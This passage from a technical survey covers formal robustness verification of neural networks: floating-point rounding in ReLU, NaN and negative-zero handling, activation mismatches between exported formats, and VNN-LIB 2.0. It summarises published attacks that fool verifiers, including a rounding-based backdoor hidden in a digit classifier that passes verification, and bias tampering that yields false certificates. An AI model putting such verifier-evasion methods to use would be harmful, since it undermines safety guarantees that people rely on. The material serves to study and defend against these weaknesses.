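ReLU adds no rounding error. For a finite input x, it returns either x or 0, and the format can represent both. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists the identity, the absolute value and hard tanh as other activation functions with this property. Leaky ReLU usually lacks it because multiplying x by α can introduce rounding error.

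The pre-activation is a sum of many terms, and rounding can change its sign. Suppose a neuron has to add 10⁸, 1, −10⁸ and −0.5. The exact sum is 0.5, but the binary32 result depends on the order:

| Order of the terms | Running sum | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁸, 1, −10⁸, −0.5 | 10⁸, 10⁸, 0, −0.5 | 0 |
| 10⁸, −10⁸, 1, −0.5 | 10⁸, 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, 10⁸ + 1 lies between the adjacent floating-point numbers 10⁸ and 10⁸ + 8, so it rounds to 10⁸ and the 1 is lost. The neuron is therefore inactive, even though its exact pre-activation is positive.

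The change of phase does not enlarge the error, because ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. The pre-activation is wrong by 1 and the output by only 0.5. The binary step function, however, can enlarge an error. In Brucker and Stell's line classifier, one robustness theorem extends to s = 5.5, exactly the threshold, where any rounding error that raised s would change the class.

Rounding also breaks some of the identities from the section on definitions. Over the real numbers, ReLU6(x) equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 6). At x = 10⁸, binary32 rounds x − 6 to 10⁸ − 8, so the formula returns 8 instead of 6. Similarly, the formula b + ReLU(a − b) for max(a, b) returns 0 instead of 1 when a = 1 and b = −10⁸. A proof that two formulas agree over the real numbers therefore does not justify replacing one with the other in deployed code.

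### NaN and negative zero

Floating-point formats also contain values that are not real numbers. A result too large for the format (above about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in binary32) becomes infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"). The formats also have two zeros, +0 and −0. Multiplying +0 by a negative weight gives −0.

The usual ways to program ReLU differ in how they treat these values. The table includes two operations from the IEEE 754 floating-point standard, maxNum (2008 edition) and maximum (2019 edition).

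| Implementation | Result for NaN | Result for −0 |
|---|---|---|
| x if x > 0, else 0 | 0 | +0 |
| 0 if x < 0, else x | NaN | −0 |
| maxNum(x, 0) | 0 | +0 or −0 |
| maximum(x, 0) | NaN | +0 |

Every comparison with NaN is false, so both conditionals take their "else" branch. If one argument is an ordinary NaN, maxNum returns the other argument, while maximum returns NaN. If the arguments are −0 and +0, the 2008 standard lets maxNum return either one, but maximum returns +0.

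All four implementations equal max(0, x) over the real numbers, so a theorem about real numbers does not capture their differences. In practice, the most important difference is how they handle NaN. An implementation that turns NaN into 0 makes a failed calculation look like an inactive neuron, and the network may go on to return a plausible answer. If the NaN reaches the output instead, the test result depends on how the property is written. Both y ≤ 2.5 and y > 2.5 are false when y is NaN, so a test that reports a violation only when y > 2.5 passes, while a test that requires y ≤ 2.5 fails.

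Negative zero is mostly harmless in a ReLU network, because it equals +0 in comparisons and adding it to a nonzero bias changes nothing. But division distinguishes the two zeros, since 1/(+0) = +∞ and 1/(−0) = −∞. A network that divides by a ReLU output can therefore behave differently under different rows of the table.

According to George and colleagues, library conventions for minima and maxima can affect a verification claim. Neither the real-number definition of ReLU nor its name determines which row describes PyTorch or ONNX Runtime, a program that runs exported networks. A library can also use different code on different processors. Users who need a guarantee about NaN and −0 should run the deployed version on both, and take the reciprocal of the result for −0 to see the sign of the zero.

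### Networks that passed verification and failed when executed

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can invalidate a robustness guarantee on a trained network. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that encodes ReLUs with binary variables. They dimmed a test image until MIPVerify could only just certify it as robust, then used the verifier to find an image within the allowed perturbation on which the correct class scored barely higher than another. Finally, they made random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to that image's pixels so that rounding might change the network's prediction.

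They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five implementations of convolution that PyTorch can use. The table shows how many of the 32 attacks succeeded in each case:

| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

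In total, 82 of the 320 attacks succeeded. The Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, was the most vulnerable on both datasets. Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier could certify, so these figures do not estimate how often ordinary images fail.

Rounding can change a network's output without changing the phase of any ReLU. In one test, Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by up to 10⁻⁶. The outputs fluctuated because of rounding errors in the sums, although every pre-activation kept its sign.

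Jia and Rinard's other attack, on a network they designed themselves, required a phase change. One class has a constant score of 10⁻⁷, and the other class's score is the output of a ReLU. They set the ReLU's bias so that its largest pre-activation over the permitted inputs is 0 in exact arithmetic. CROWN, the linear-relaxation method, proved that the ReLU is always inactive, so the class with the constant score should always win. For each of the five implementations, they found an input on which rounding made the ReLU active and its class won. The scores are tiny, but a later layer can multiply them by 10⁷ to bring them to an ordinary size.

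Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, exploited rounding inside the verifier. Their network has a ReLU whose pre-activation reaches ω − ω + 1 for some inputs, where ω is a very large weight. The exact value is 1, and the deployed network computes it correctly because it adds the bias, 1, last. A solver that computes ω + 1 − ω gets 0 in 64-bit arithmetic once ω is large enough, so it misses the inputs that the network assigns to the other class.

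Zombori and colleagues tested 500 values of another weight with 17 values of ω, from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰. In all 8,500 cases, MIPVerify wrongly reported that the class never changes, with each of three solvers. Such large weights are easy to spot, so they also spread ω over 20 or 50 layers of smaller weights. The attack still worked on more than 92% of the networks in every group at ω = 2⁵⁴, and on all of them at larger values.

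They also described how to build this switch into a digit classifier as a backdoor. The combined network passes verification just as the original does, but a top-left pixel brighter than 0.05 triggers behaviour the attacker chose. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would remove this weakness, because here the deployed network agrees with the real-number model. It would not help when rounding makes the deployed network differ from that model.

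George and colleagues cite Szász and colleagues (2025) for the more general argument that a verifier can be sound for the real-number model and still give no guarantee about the deployed network. An attacker could exploit this gap with the neuron whose terms are 10⁸, 1, −10⁸ and −0.5. It outputs 0 on a machine that adds the terms in one order and 0.5 on a machine that adds them in the other, so later layers could use its output to change the class on only one of the machines. A verifier that considers only the exact value, 0.5, cannot detect this difference.

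### How much protection a margin gives

Incomplete methods have some margin for rounding error because their bounds are loose. Jia and Rinard found that CROWN certified 29 of their 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed images they had used against MIPVerify. Murray investigated whether this margin is large enough to absorb rounding error.

Murray tested the Dafny certifier from the section on linear bounds, whose Lipschitz constants depend only on the weight matrices. The certifier computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked soundness proof, so any failure had to come from the network's rounding. For each of the certifier's three original models, Murray quickly collected 30 pairs of inputs that refute a certificate in binary32. The inputs in each pair were between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart, far below any change of practical interest. With 16-bit execution, the distances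 were larger, between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³.

Murray found no false certificate for any test image at the distances people normally certify, which are between 0.141 and 0.3 for these models. The search covered only images with 8-bit pixel values and could have missed some false certificates. Still, the result suggests that rounding poses little danger to these models when nobody has tampered with them.

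Murray then tampered with them. Adding a constant bias of 10⁶ or more to every neuron in the last hidden layer, and subtracting its effect in the output layer, leaves the certifier's Lipschitz constants unchanged. In real arithmetic the two changes cancel, apart from a small effect on which ReLUs are active. In binary32 they do not, because numbers near 10⁶ are 1/16 apart and the network loses the finer digits of its hidden values. The certifier then issued false certificates for ordinary test images at the standard distances:

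| Model | Bias | False certificates found | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10⁶ | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3 × 10⁶ | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 × 10⁶ | 370 | 7.9% |

The MNIST model's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, so an accuracy test would hardly reveal the change. The counts are lower bounds because the search was incomplete.

Ordinary programming errors can do more damage than rounding. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* describes an older certifier that miscalculated its Lipschitz constant. On a model designed to exploit the bug, it reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust. The paper gives counterexamples for 8,682 of the images certified as robust. A proof over the real numbers rules out that kind of error, but not Murray's.

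### Bounding the rounding error

One remedy keeps the real-number proof and adds a bound on how far rounding can move the result. The usual model says that a rounded operation returns

(x ∘ y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

where x ∘ y is the exact result and u is 2⁻²⁴ for binary32. The model assumes that nothing overflows. Multiplication and division also need a tiny absolute error term for results close to 0, where the format has fewer significant digits.

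In the small network from the first section, all weights are 1 or −1, so only the three additions introduce rounding error. Each pre-activation has absolute value at most 2, so its error is at most 2u. ReLU does not increase this error, and the final addition contributes about 2u more. If the inputs are binary32 numbers in the square [−1, 1]², the computed y therefore differs from the exact one by less than 4 × 10⁻⁷. Since the exact y is at most 2, the claim y ≤ 2.5 also holds for the binary32 program.

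The same method cannot determine the neuron's phase when the terms are 10⁸, 1, −10⁸ and −0.5. Their exact sum is 0.5, but the error bound for a sum of n terms is about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, which here is about 36. The bound is this wide because it has to hold for every order of summation.

Flocq, a Coq library for floating-point proofs, provides the pattern for formalizing such arguments. It separates the format, which is the set of representable numbers, from the rounding rule, which maps each exact result to one of them. George and colleagues follow this design in Lean, with a rounding model that computes each operation over the real numbers and then rounds the result. Each operation has a lemma that derives an error bound on its output from error bounds on its inputs, and induction over the computation graph combines the lemmas. These models use real numbers,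 so they have no NaN or infinity.

Murray extends the Lipschitz method in a similar way. The original certifier requires the winning class to lead by more than Lε, where L is the Lipschitz constant and ε is the permitted change to the input. Murray requires the lead to exceed Lε by enough to cover the rounding error at every input within ε of the original image.

Increasing the Lipschitz constant L would not work, because rounding can make the computed function jump. Over the real numbers, (10⁸ + x) − 10⁸ equals x and has Lipschitz constant 1. In binary32, it evaluates to 0 at x = 4 and to 8 at the next representable x, which is about 0.0000005 larger.

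Murray proved the theory in Rocq, including conditions that rule out overflow, but took some standard facts about matrix norms as axioms. The program that certifies images is a separate, unverified Python implementation. It rejected every false certificate that Murray had found and took milliseconds per image. It certified slightly fewer images than the real-number method, and the loss was noticeable only on CIFAR-10. Measuring the model's actual rounding errors before deployment, by running it at higher precision, recovered most of that loss.

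These experiments used dense networks, and deeper models may be harder. *TAO* (2025) computes rounding bounds for individual PyTorch operations but calls it impractical to propagate them through a whole deep network. It checks each operation separately, which can show that a machine carried out each one within its tolerance but gives no bound on the final output.

### A bit-level model and its link to hardware

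A rounding model cannot be used to reason about NaN or negative zero, so George and colleagues also define binary32 in Lean bit by bit, including infinities, NaN, both zeros and the subnormal numbers near 0. Users can run these definitions and prove theorems about them, whereas Lean's kernel cannot inspect the operations of the built-in Float types.

A theorem connects the two models. If x and y are finite and the result does not overflow, the bit-level operation returns exactly

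round(x ∘ y).

This holds for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square roots, minima and maxima, and for expressions built from them. Rounding doesn't change a maximum because the result is one of the two inputs, so the theorem includes the fact that ReLU is exact. Error bounds from the rounding model therefore apply to the bit-level program as long as every intermediate value stays finite. Each network needs its own proof of that condition, which is easy for the small network because no value exceeds 4.

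Neither model describes a physical processor, so George and colleagues explicitly assume that the runtime's operations return the same results as the bit-level model. In their printed outline, the conditions for addition and multiplication apply only to finite numbers, but the condition for ReLU applies to every input and requires the result to equal the model's maximum of x and +0. A runtime that handles NaN or −0 differently therefore fails the ReLU condition even if it is correct on all other inputs.

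Besides agreeing on single operations, the runtime must perform the same operations in the same order. GPUs split long sums into parts and add them in parallel, sometimes in an order that changes between runs. Some processors combine a multiplication and an addition and round only once, and some replace very small results with 0. Murray's theory has a version for processors that replace small results this way, but its proof is on paper and not in Rocq. George and colleagues offer fixed-order sums for some GPU operations and leave the proof for particular hardware to future work.

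Running the bit-level model is also slow. George and colleagues timed one step of a method that trains a controller and searches for states that violate its stability conditions. With 10 candidate states and one search step, PyTorch took about 0.015 seconds, while TorchLean with bit-level arithmetic took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long. PyTorch found violations at 9 of the 10 candidates and TorchLean at 7. The two runs used different software throughout, so the comparison does not show how much of either difference comes from the arithmetic. It suggests, however, that the bit-level model is better suited to checking small calculations than to training.

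### Outward rounding and exact programs

Interval methods can account for rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If the terms are added in the order 10⁸, 1, −10⁸, −0.5, the first addition gives the interval [10⁸, 10⁸ + 8]. The next two give [0, 8] and [−0.5, 7.5], so ReLU's output lies in [0, 7.5]. This interval contains both the exact answer, 0.5, and the computed answer, 0. With ordinary rounding, both ends of the first interval would be 10⁸, and the interval would exclude the exact sum, 10⁸ + 1.

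The guarantee still depends on the order of addition. For the order 10⁸, −10⁸, 1, −0.5, every step is exact, so outward rounding gives the single value 0.5 for the output. This result is correct for the real-number network but excludes the 0 returned by a machine that adds in the other order. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results cover, since switching to Winograd convolution or a shorter number format can invalidate those results. They reject the simpler fix of verifying a slightly larger ε than needed, because nothing guarantees that the extra margin exceeds the rounding error.

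George and colleagues prove that their outward-rounded operations enclose the exact results. In larger tools, the widening can cause many proofs to fail. Murray compared the new certifier with ERAN, an older verifier that accounts for floating-point rounding. In binary32, ERAN's GPU version certified almost nothing on four of five image models, mainly because it allowed too much for its own rounding error. Murray's certifier proved more images robust on four of the five, almost tied on the other, and was more than ten times as fast.

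A network can also be designed to remove rounding errors. Jia and Rinard suggest making every activation a multiple of some number s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁. Every exact weighted sum is then a multiple of s₀s₁, provided the bias is too. If the computed sum is always within E of the exact one and s₀s₁ > 2E, rounding it to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value, whatever the order of addition. Each ReLU then gets the right input and is in the right phase. However, the network must use coarser numbers, and Jia and Rinard note that there is much less research on training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones.

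The most precise option is to verify the floating-point program itself, with every rounding step as part of its definition. For the small network, this can prove that the computed y never exceeds 2, whereas the error bound above proves only that it is at most 2 + 4 × 10⁻⁷. If both ReLUs are active and one pre-activation is above 1, the other is at most 1, and their rounding errors add up to at most 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴. The next binary32 number after 2 is 2 + 2⁻²², so the final addition rounds any excess this small back to 2. In the remaining cases, the computed terms already add up to at most 2.

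This argument depends on the exact spacing of binary32 numbers, and a similar argument for a large network would have to account for millions of rounding steps. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that SMT solvers can in principle represent floating-point arithmetic exactly, but that those used for neural networks all relied on inexact arithmetic for speed.

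## How activation functions change meaning between frameworks

The theorems in earlier sections are about networks already inside a prover or verifier. People usually train networks in PyTorch or TensorFlow and transfer them to these tools in an exchange file, which often identifies an activation function only by name and a few settings. If the program that reads the file assigns a different function to that name, later proofs can still be correct, but they are about a different network from the one trained. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes this problem as two implementations of one network that may differ.

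### What an exported file contains

Brucker and Stell's Isabelle library reads networks exported from TensorFlow.js, the JavaScript version of TensorFlow. Each export consists of a binary file with the weights and biases and a JSON file that describes the layers. For each dense layer of the compass network, the JSON file gives only the word "linear" for the activation function, with no formula. The importer supports 18 activation functions, and the library defines each one.

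The compass file also records that Keras 2.10.0, TensorFlow's interface for building networks, generated the model. Brucker and Stell match their definitions to the names in TensorFlow 2.8.0, an earlier release. The difference doesn't affect compass, which uses only "linear", but for other functions it makes sense to check whether the definition changed between releases. Isabelle checks the definitions in their table but not the TensorFlow names beside them, one of which is misspelled ("thanh").

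Most verifiers read ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that stores a network as a graph whose nodes refer to operators by name. An operator's meaning can depend on the version of the operator set, so George and colleagues note that each model has to specify the version it uses. To know which function a node computes, a reader needs the operator's name, the version and the node's settings, such as the slope of a leaky ReLU.

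Exporting a network can also change it. Some exporters run the program on one input and record the operations it performs, a method called tracing. George and colleagues warn that tracing can miss control flow, such as a choice between two branches. Suppose a programmer writes leaky ReLU as "if x > 0, return x; otherwise, return 0.01x", and the exporter traces it at x = 1. The recorded graph contains only the first branch, so it returns x for every input. At x = −10, it gives −10 instead of −0.1.

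### Two versions of hard sigmoid

Hard sigmoid is a piecewise-affine substitute for sigmoid that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. Brucker and Stell's definition, which they match to TensorFlow 2.8.0, has slope 0.2 and reaches its limits at ±2.5. A version with slope 1/6 and limits at ±3 fits the same description but gives different values:

| Pre-activation | Slope 0.2, limits ±2.5 | Slope 1/6, limits ±3 |
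|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.667 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.917 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Both versions are continuous and have three affine pieces, so either would pass the univalence check in the Coq record. But only the first satisfies a theorem that the output is 1 whenever the pre-activation is at least 2.5. The choice of version can also change a classification. If a competing class has a constant score of 0.95, the neuron's class wins at a pre-activation of 2.5 under the first version but loses under the second.

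A few test images may not reveal the mismatch. The two versions differ by v/30 for a pre-activation v between −2.5 and 2.5, and they agree beyond ±3. With the 0.001 tolerance that Brucker and Stell used for compass, a test of a hard-sigmoid output will not detect the wrong slope if the pre-activation's absolute value is below 0.03 or at least 3. A single neuron with weight 1, bias 0 and input 2.5 is a much better test, because the difference is largest at that input.

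A user can correct this mismatch by dividing the neuron's weights and bias by 1.2, without writing a new definition. Since v/6 = 0.2 · (v/1.2), the first version then gives the same output as the second does with the original weights and bias. The correction is exact over the real numbers, but floating-point division may introduce small rounding errors.

### Thresholds, slopes and GELU

Brucker and Stell match TensorFlow's relu to two Isabelle functions. With TensorFlow's default parameters it corresponds to the ordinary relu, and otherwise to generalized_relu, which without a cap returns αv up to and including the threshold t, and v above it. Another natural definition measures the sloped part from the threshold, returning α(v − t) if v < t, and v otherwise. With α = 0.1 and t = 1, the two give:

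| Input | Isabelle's generalized_relu | Slope measured from the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

If t = 0, the two definitions agree everywhere. If α = 0 and t is not 0, they differ only at the threshold, which a random test input is unlikely to hit. The matching names do not prove that TensorFlow uses Isabelle's formula for every choice of parameters. Anyone importing a network with a non-zero threshold can check which formula the framework uses by running its function at t and at one input below t.

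For leaky ReLU, the usual risk is a missing slope. If a file omits the slope and two programs fill in different defaults, they build different functions. For an input of −10, a slope of 0.01 gives −0.1 and a slope of 0.3 gives −3. The univalence proof cannot detect this mismatch because it holds for every slope. Isabelle's prelu avoids the problem by having no default, so its user must always state the slope α. The library defines prelu, but it is not among the 18 functions that the TensorFlow.js importer supports.

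GELU is a smooth function with two common formulas. The exact one multiplies v by the probability that a standard normal variable is at most v, and the other approximates that probability with tanh. At v = 2.7, the exact formula gives about 2.6906 and the approximation about 2.6911. Brucker and Stell define only the approximation, and their table lists no Isabelle counterpart for TensorFlow's exact GELU. They mention that another Isabelle library has the error function needed to define the exact version.

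The importer also has only one entry for GELU, so the library cannot currently translate a network trained with the exact formula faithfully. The difference at 2.7 is about half the 0.001 tolerance used in the compass comparison, so a test with that tolerance could miss the substitution. The next section covers proofs about GELU, which is not piecewise affine.

### Weights in the wrong order

An importer can match each name to the right activation function and still pass that function the wrong pre-activations. In the TensorFlow.js file for compass, the first weight matrix has nine rows and three columns, with one row for each input. The Coq model needs one row for each output, so an importer would have to transpose the matrix. Without the transpose, Coq would reject the layer because the dimensions would not match.

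Type checking does not catch a transposed matrix when the matrix is square, because its dimensions stay the same. In Aleksandrov and Völlinger's example network, with weights [2.7 0; 1 0.01] and biases 1 and 0.25, the input (0, 1) gives the pre-activations 1 and 0.26. Transposing the matrix changes them to 2 and 0.26, and Coq accepts both versions. The small network from the first section would not expose the mistake either, because its matrix [1 1; 1 −1] is its own transpose.

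George and colleagues list other errors of this kind, including wrong padding at the edge of an image and data preprocessing that differs between training and verification. For example, a training program may divide pixel values by 255 so that the network receives inputs from 0 to 1. If the verifier skips this division and examines inputs from 0 to 255, it analyzes values the network never receives in use.

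Even a correct import can change the weights slightly. In the Isabelle definition generated for compass, one number appears as −2.398796558380127 in a layer's initialization settings and as −2.3987966 among the imported weights. The longer number is an exact 32-bit value, and the shorter one has enough digits to identify it. Isabelle treats the shorter decimal as an exact real number, so its weight differs from the original by about 4 × 10⁻⁸. A theorem proved in Isabelle is therefore about the rounded network, and a proof with a very small margin would need an argument that covers both the rounded and original networks.

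### How importers establish fidelity

Isabelle's importer is ordinary program code that parses the JSON file, decodes the binary file and creates the definitions. The kernel accepts the definitions even if the importer has misread a weight. Aleksandrov and Völlinger point out that users have to show that the import is correct separately for each network. Retraining changes the weights, so users have to repeat the check.

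In Brucker and Stell's work, Isabelle can import test data for comparisons and store a copy of the network description, with the weights filled in, as a formal object. Another command writes this copy back to a file, which a user can compare with the original. This comparison can find a missing layer or a wrong weight, but not a wrong formula for hard sigmoid, because both files contain only the function's name.

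A verified converter replaces many of these separate checks with a single proof. *A Formally Verified Neural Network Converter for the Interactive Theorem Prover Coq* (Gummersbach, Völlinger and Aleksandrov, 2026) presents the first one for a theorem prover. It grew out of work that Aleksandrov and Völlinger described in 2023, when the unfinished converter was meant to turn ONNX files into networks in their Coq model. They contrasted it with the Python script used for Bagnall and Stewart's earlier Coq model, because that script had no guarantee of correctness.

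In 2023, Gummersbach and colleagues described their converter as mostly written in Coq, with its core functionality verified. By that description, some code is outside Coq and some functions have no proof, and anyone relying on the converter has to trust them. They say the converter narrows the gap between the environment where a network runs and the one where people verify it.

To see what a proof about conversion can cover, write C(m) for the Coq network that a converter produces from a file m, and ⟦m⟧ for the function that the file represents. Full correctness means that

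C(m)(x) = ⟦m⟧(x) for every input x.

Such a theorem would rule out transposed matrices, lost biases and layers in the wrong order. But somebody first has to define ⟦m⟧ in Coq, and ONNX has no official formal semantics to copy. If that definition gave hard sigmoid the wrong slope and the converter used the same slope, the theorem would still be provable. People would therefore still have to check how ⟦m⟧ defines each operator, but they could do so once instead of for every network.

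Users can import a PyTorch model into TorchLean in several ways, including loading its weights into a network they have written in Lean, or capturing its graph and translating it into TorchLean's own format. With the first method, users have to specify the activation functions themselves, because the weights don't indicate whether the original network used ReLU or leaky ReLU with a fixed slope.

For the contest problems, Lean checks the shapes, operator tags and order of the nodes it receives from the Python conversion script, but the script remains part of the trusted base. George and colleagues also run regression tests for cases where rewriting a graph or changing the software that runs it alters the result.

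A different approach starts from the source program instead of an exported file. *ProofWright* (2025) describes a tool for verifying GPU code. The tool represents a PyTorch program as a graph and translates the graph into Rocq using a library of formal operator definitions. This part of the tool uses no language model, to keep the specification trustworthy. The translation and the definitions still have to match PyTorch, and most of the definitions use integers or real numbers, so they leave out rounding.

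The most direct remedy is to avoid translating between two separately written models. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* proposes a single language that compiles to both machine-learning software and verifiers. TorchLean takes a similar approach for networks written in Lean from the start. This removes the import step, but the compilers and the fast code that runs the network still need proofs or tests.

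### ONNX versions and the safety profile

ONNX's operator-set versions help keep old models stable, since a program can look up which version of an operator a file uses. But developers of two programs can interpret the same documentation differently, and a proof assistant cannot use a definition written in prose, so someone has to turn that definition into mathematics, including the defaults and the boundary cases.

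*CAMUS* (2019) introduced ONNX2SMT, a tool that translates ONNX networks into SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. SMT-LIB has a fixed semantics, so the resulting problem is unambiguous. But the translator has to choose a formula for each operator, and if it chooses a wrong one, the problem will describe a different function from the network's.

An official formal definition of the ONNX operators would give translators a common reference. In 2024 the ONNX community formed a working group on a Safety-Related Profile to develop the semantics of a subset of ONNX. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group had announced no release date as of 2026. Until the group publishes its work, each verified importer needs its own definition of the operators.

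*Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) studies ONNX converters already in use through a user survey, a failure analysis and a set of synthetic models. Synthetic models are useful for testing activation functions because their designer can set pre-activations to exact threshold and limit values, which ordinary test images may never produce.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 fixes

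The annual verification contest states its properties in a language called VNN-LIB. *Standardization of Neural Networks Verification*, an earlier paper on the standard by Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, treats a network as a composition of operators, each a function on tensors (arrays of numbers). It leaves the definitions of those functions to the model file.

Roy and colleagues note that the first version of VNN-LIB had no formal syntax or semantics, allowed only one network with one input and one output, and didn't let users specify which kind of numbers a solver should use. A formal semantics was hard to add because VNN-LIB keeps the network in a separate ONNX file. Roy and colleagues defend that separation because it lets people verify the same file they deploy, whereas translating the network into SMT-LIB creates a second copy that nobody runs.

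Their solution is to define the language relative to a "network theory", a list of things that any model format must supply. A network theory has to provide:

- the numeric types, such as 32-bit floating point, and the values each type contains;
- rules for which models are valid and what input and output shapes they have;
- the mathematical function that a model computes at each node's output;
- the meaning of arithmetic and comparisons on these numbers.

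Each version of the ONNX operator set has its own network theory. A solver reads the version from the model file, so the same query can work with a newer version of ONNX. If a query includes models with different operator-set versions, the solver should currently report an error. Roy and colleagues say discussions are under way on how to relax this rule for compatible versions.

With the new syntax, the search for a violation of y ≤ 2.5 in the small network looks like this, leaving out the line with the version number:

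```
(declare-network small
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

The word "real" allows the solver to treat the network as a function on real numbers, even if the deployed network uses floating-point numbers. Roy and colleagues included this option because many existing solvers already work this way. A user who writes "real" accepts that the answer may be wrong for the deployed network because of rounding. If the query names a floating-point type, the solver's answer must hold for floating-point arithmetic, and the network theory determines how comparisons treat NaN.

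Roy and colleagues formalized the whole standard in Agda, another proof assistant, to check that its definitions are consistent. Others can build on this work to prove that solvers or translations of queries are correct. However, the formalization does not define ReLU or hard sigmoid, because these belong to the network theory. VNN-LIB 2.0 therefore gives a query a precise meaning only once the meaning of the model is known, and it leaves the meaning of the model to ONNX. A proof about a particular ReLU solver would still need a definition of ONNX's ReLU.

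### Comparing two versions of a network

The new language also allows several networks in one query, so a verifier can check some conversions. The user declares the original network and the converted one, requires their inputs to be equal, and asks for an input on which their outputs differ by more than, say, 0.001. If a sound verifier reports that none exists, the two networks agree to within 0.001 on the whole input set, not just on test images. For two hard-sigmoid neurons with slopes 0.2 and 1/6, the verifier would find a difference, for example at a pre-activation of 2.5.

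With the first version of VNN-LIB, people had to merge the two ONNX models into one before asking such a question, so they verified a different file from the ones they deployed. In version 2.0 they can keep the files separate and state that the networks have the same graph but different weights. A solver can then reuse results from one network when it analyses the other. Roy and colleagues intend this for comparing a network before and after retraining or quantization.

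The language does not convert between numeric types, so a query cannot directly compare a quantized network's integer output with a 32-bit floating-point one. Declaring both networks as "real" makes the comparison possible but also allows the solver to ignore rounding, which may be part of the difference the user wants to measure.

The comparison can detect that an exporter wrote 1/6 where the original file had 0.2, but only if the verifier also uses the slope given in each file. If the verifier ignores those slopes and applies its own default to both networks, the comparison will show no difference.

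## Activation functions that are not piecewise affine

GELU is a smooth function with no straight pieces, and Isabelle's TensorFlow importer supports only its approximate form. Large language models rely on functions of this kind. These models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers. An attention layer uses softmax to turn a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and determine how much each word of a text influences the others. A feed-forward layer applies an activation function to each neuron separately, like the networks in earlier sections.

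The first transformers used ReLU in their feed-forward layers, and Google's BERT (2018) used GELU instead. Many newer open-weight models use SwiGLU, which passes one pre-activation through the function SiLU and multiplies the result by a second pre-activation:

SiLU(u) = u · sigmoid(u) and SwiGLU(u, v) = SiLU(u) · v.

Meta's Llama 3 models (2024), for example, use SiLU, which is not piecewise affine. The largest has 405 billion parameters and evaluates SiLU about 6.7 million times for every token (a word or part of a word). Companies rarely publish the architectures of their strongest closed models, so outsiders cannot check which activation functions those models use.

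### Why straight pieces do not fit

Write σ for the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If σ were affine on some interval, its second derivative would be 0 throughout that interval. The second derivative is

σ″(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x))(1 − 2σ(x)),

and σ(x) always lies strictly between 0 and 1, so σ″ is 0 only where σ(x) = 1/2, at x = 0. A piecewise-affine (PWA) record can therefore match σ at isolated points but never on a whole interval.

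Softmax has the same problem. For two scores a and b, it gives the first the weight eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), which equals σ(a − b). The multiplication in SwiGLU is a further obstacle. Even with ReLU in place of SiLU, the output for positive u would be uv, which is the parabola u² along the line u = v.

A curved function in the last layer often doesn't make verification harder. The sigmoid σ is increasing, so σ(z) ≤ 0.95 is equivalent to z ≤ ln 19 ≈ 2.94, which is a linear condition on the pre-activation. Softmax preserves the order of its inputs, so a classifier picks the same class with or without it. Such claims can therefore still be proved exactly for a ReLU network that ends in either function. Verification is harder when curved functions appear in the hidden layers or softmax appears inside attention.

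### Theorems about the exact sigmoid

One way to handle a curved activation function is to define it exactly and prove facts about it. Bryant, Woodcock and Foster (2025) do this in Isabelle in *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function*. They define sigmoid as eˣ/(1 + eˣ), while Brucker and Stell's library uses 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A lemma proves the two formulas equal by multiplying the numerator and denominator of the first by e⁻ˣ. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, they can give different results. At x = 100, eˣ overflows to infinity, so the first formula gives infinity/infinity, which is NaN, while the second gives 1.

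Bryant and colleagues prove that σ is increasing, that its limits are 0 and 1, and that it has derivatives of every order. Their formula for the n-th derivative is

σ⁽ⁿ⁾(x) = Σ (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ (k − 1)! S(n + 1, k) σ(x)ᵏ, summed over k from 1 to n + 1,

where S(n + 1, k) is the number of ways to divide n + 1 objects into k non-empty groups. For n = 2 the sum is σ − 3σ² + 2σ³, which factors into the expression for σ″ above. The limit proof also gives a usable estimate, 1 − σ(x) < e⁻ˣ for every x. Beyond x = 7, for example, σ is within 0.001 of 1.

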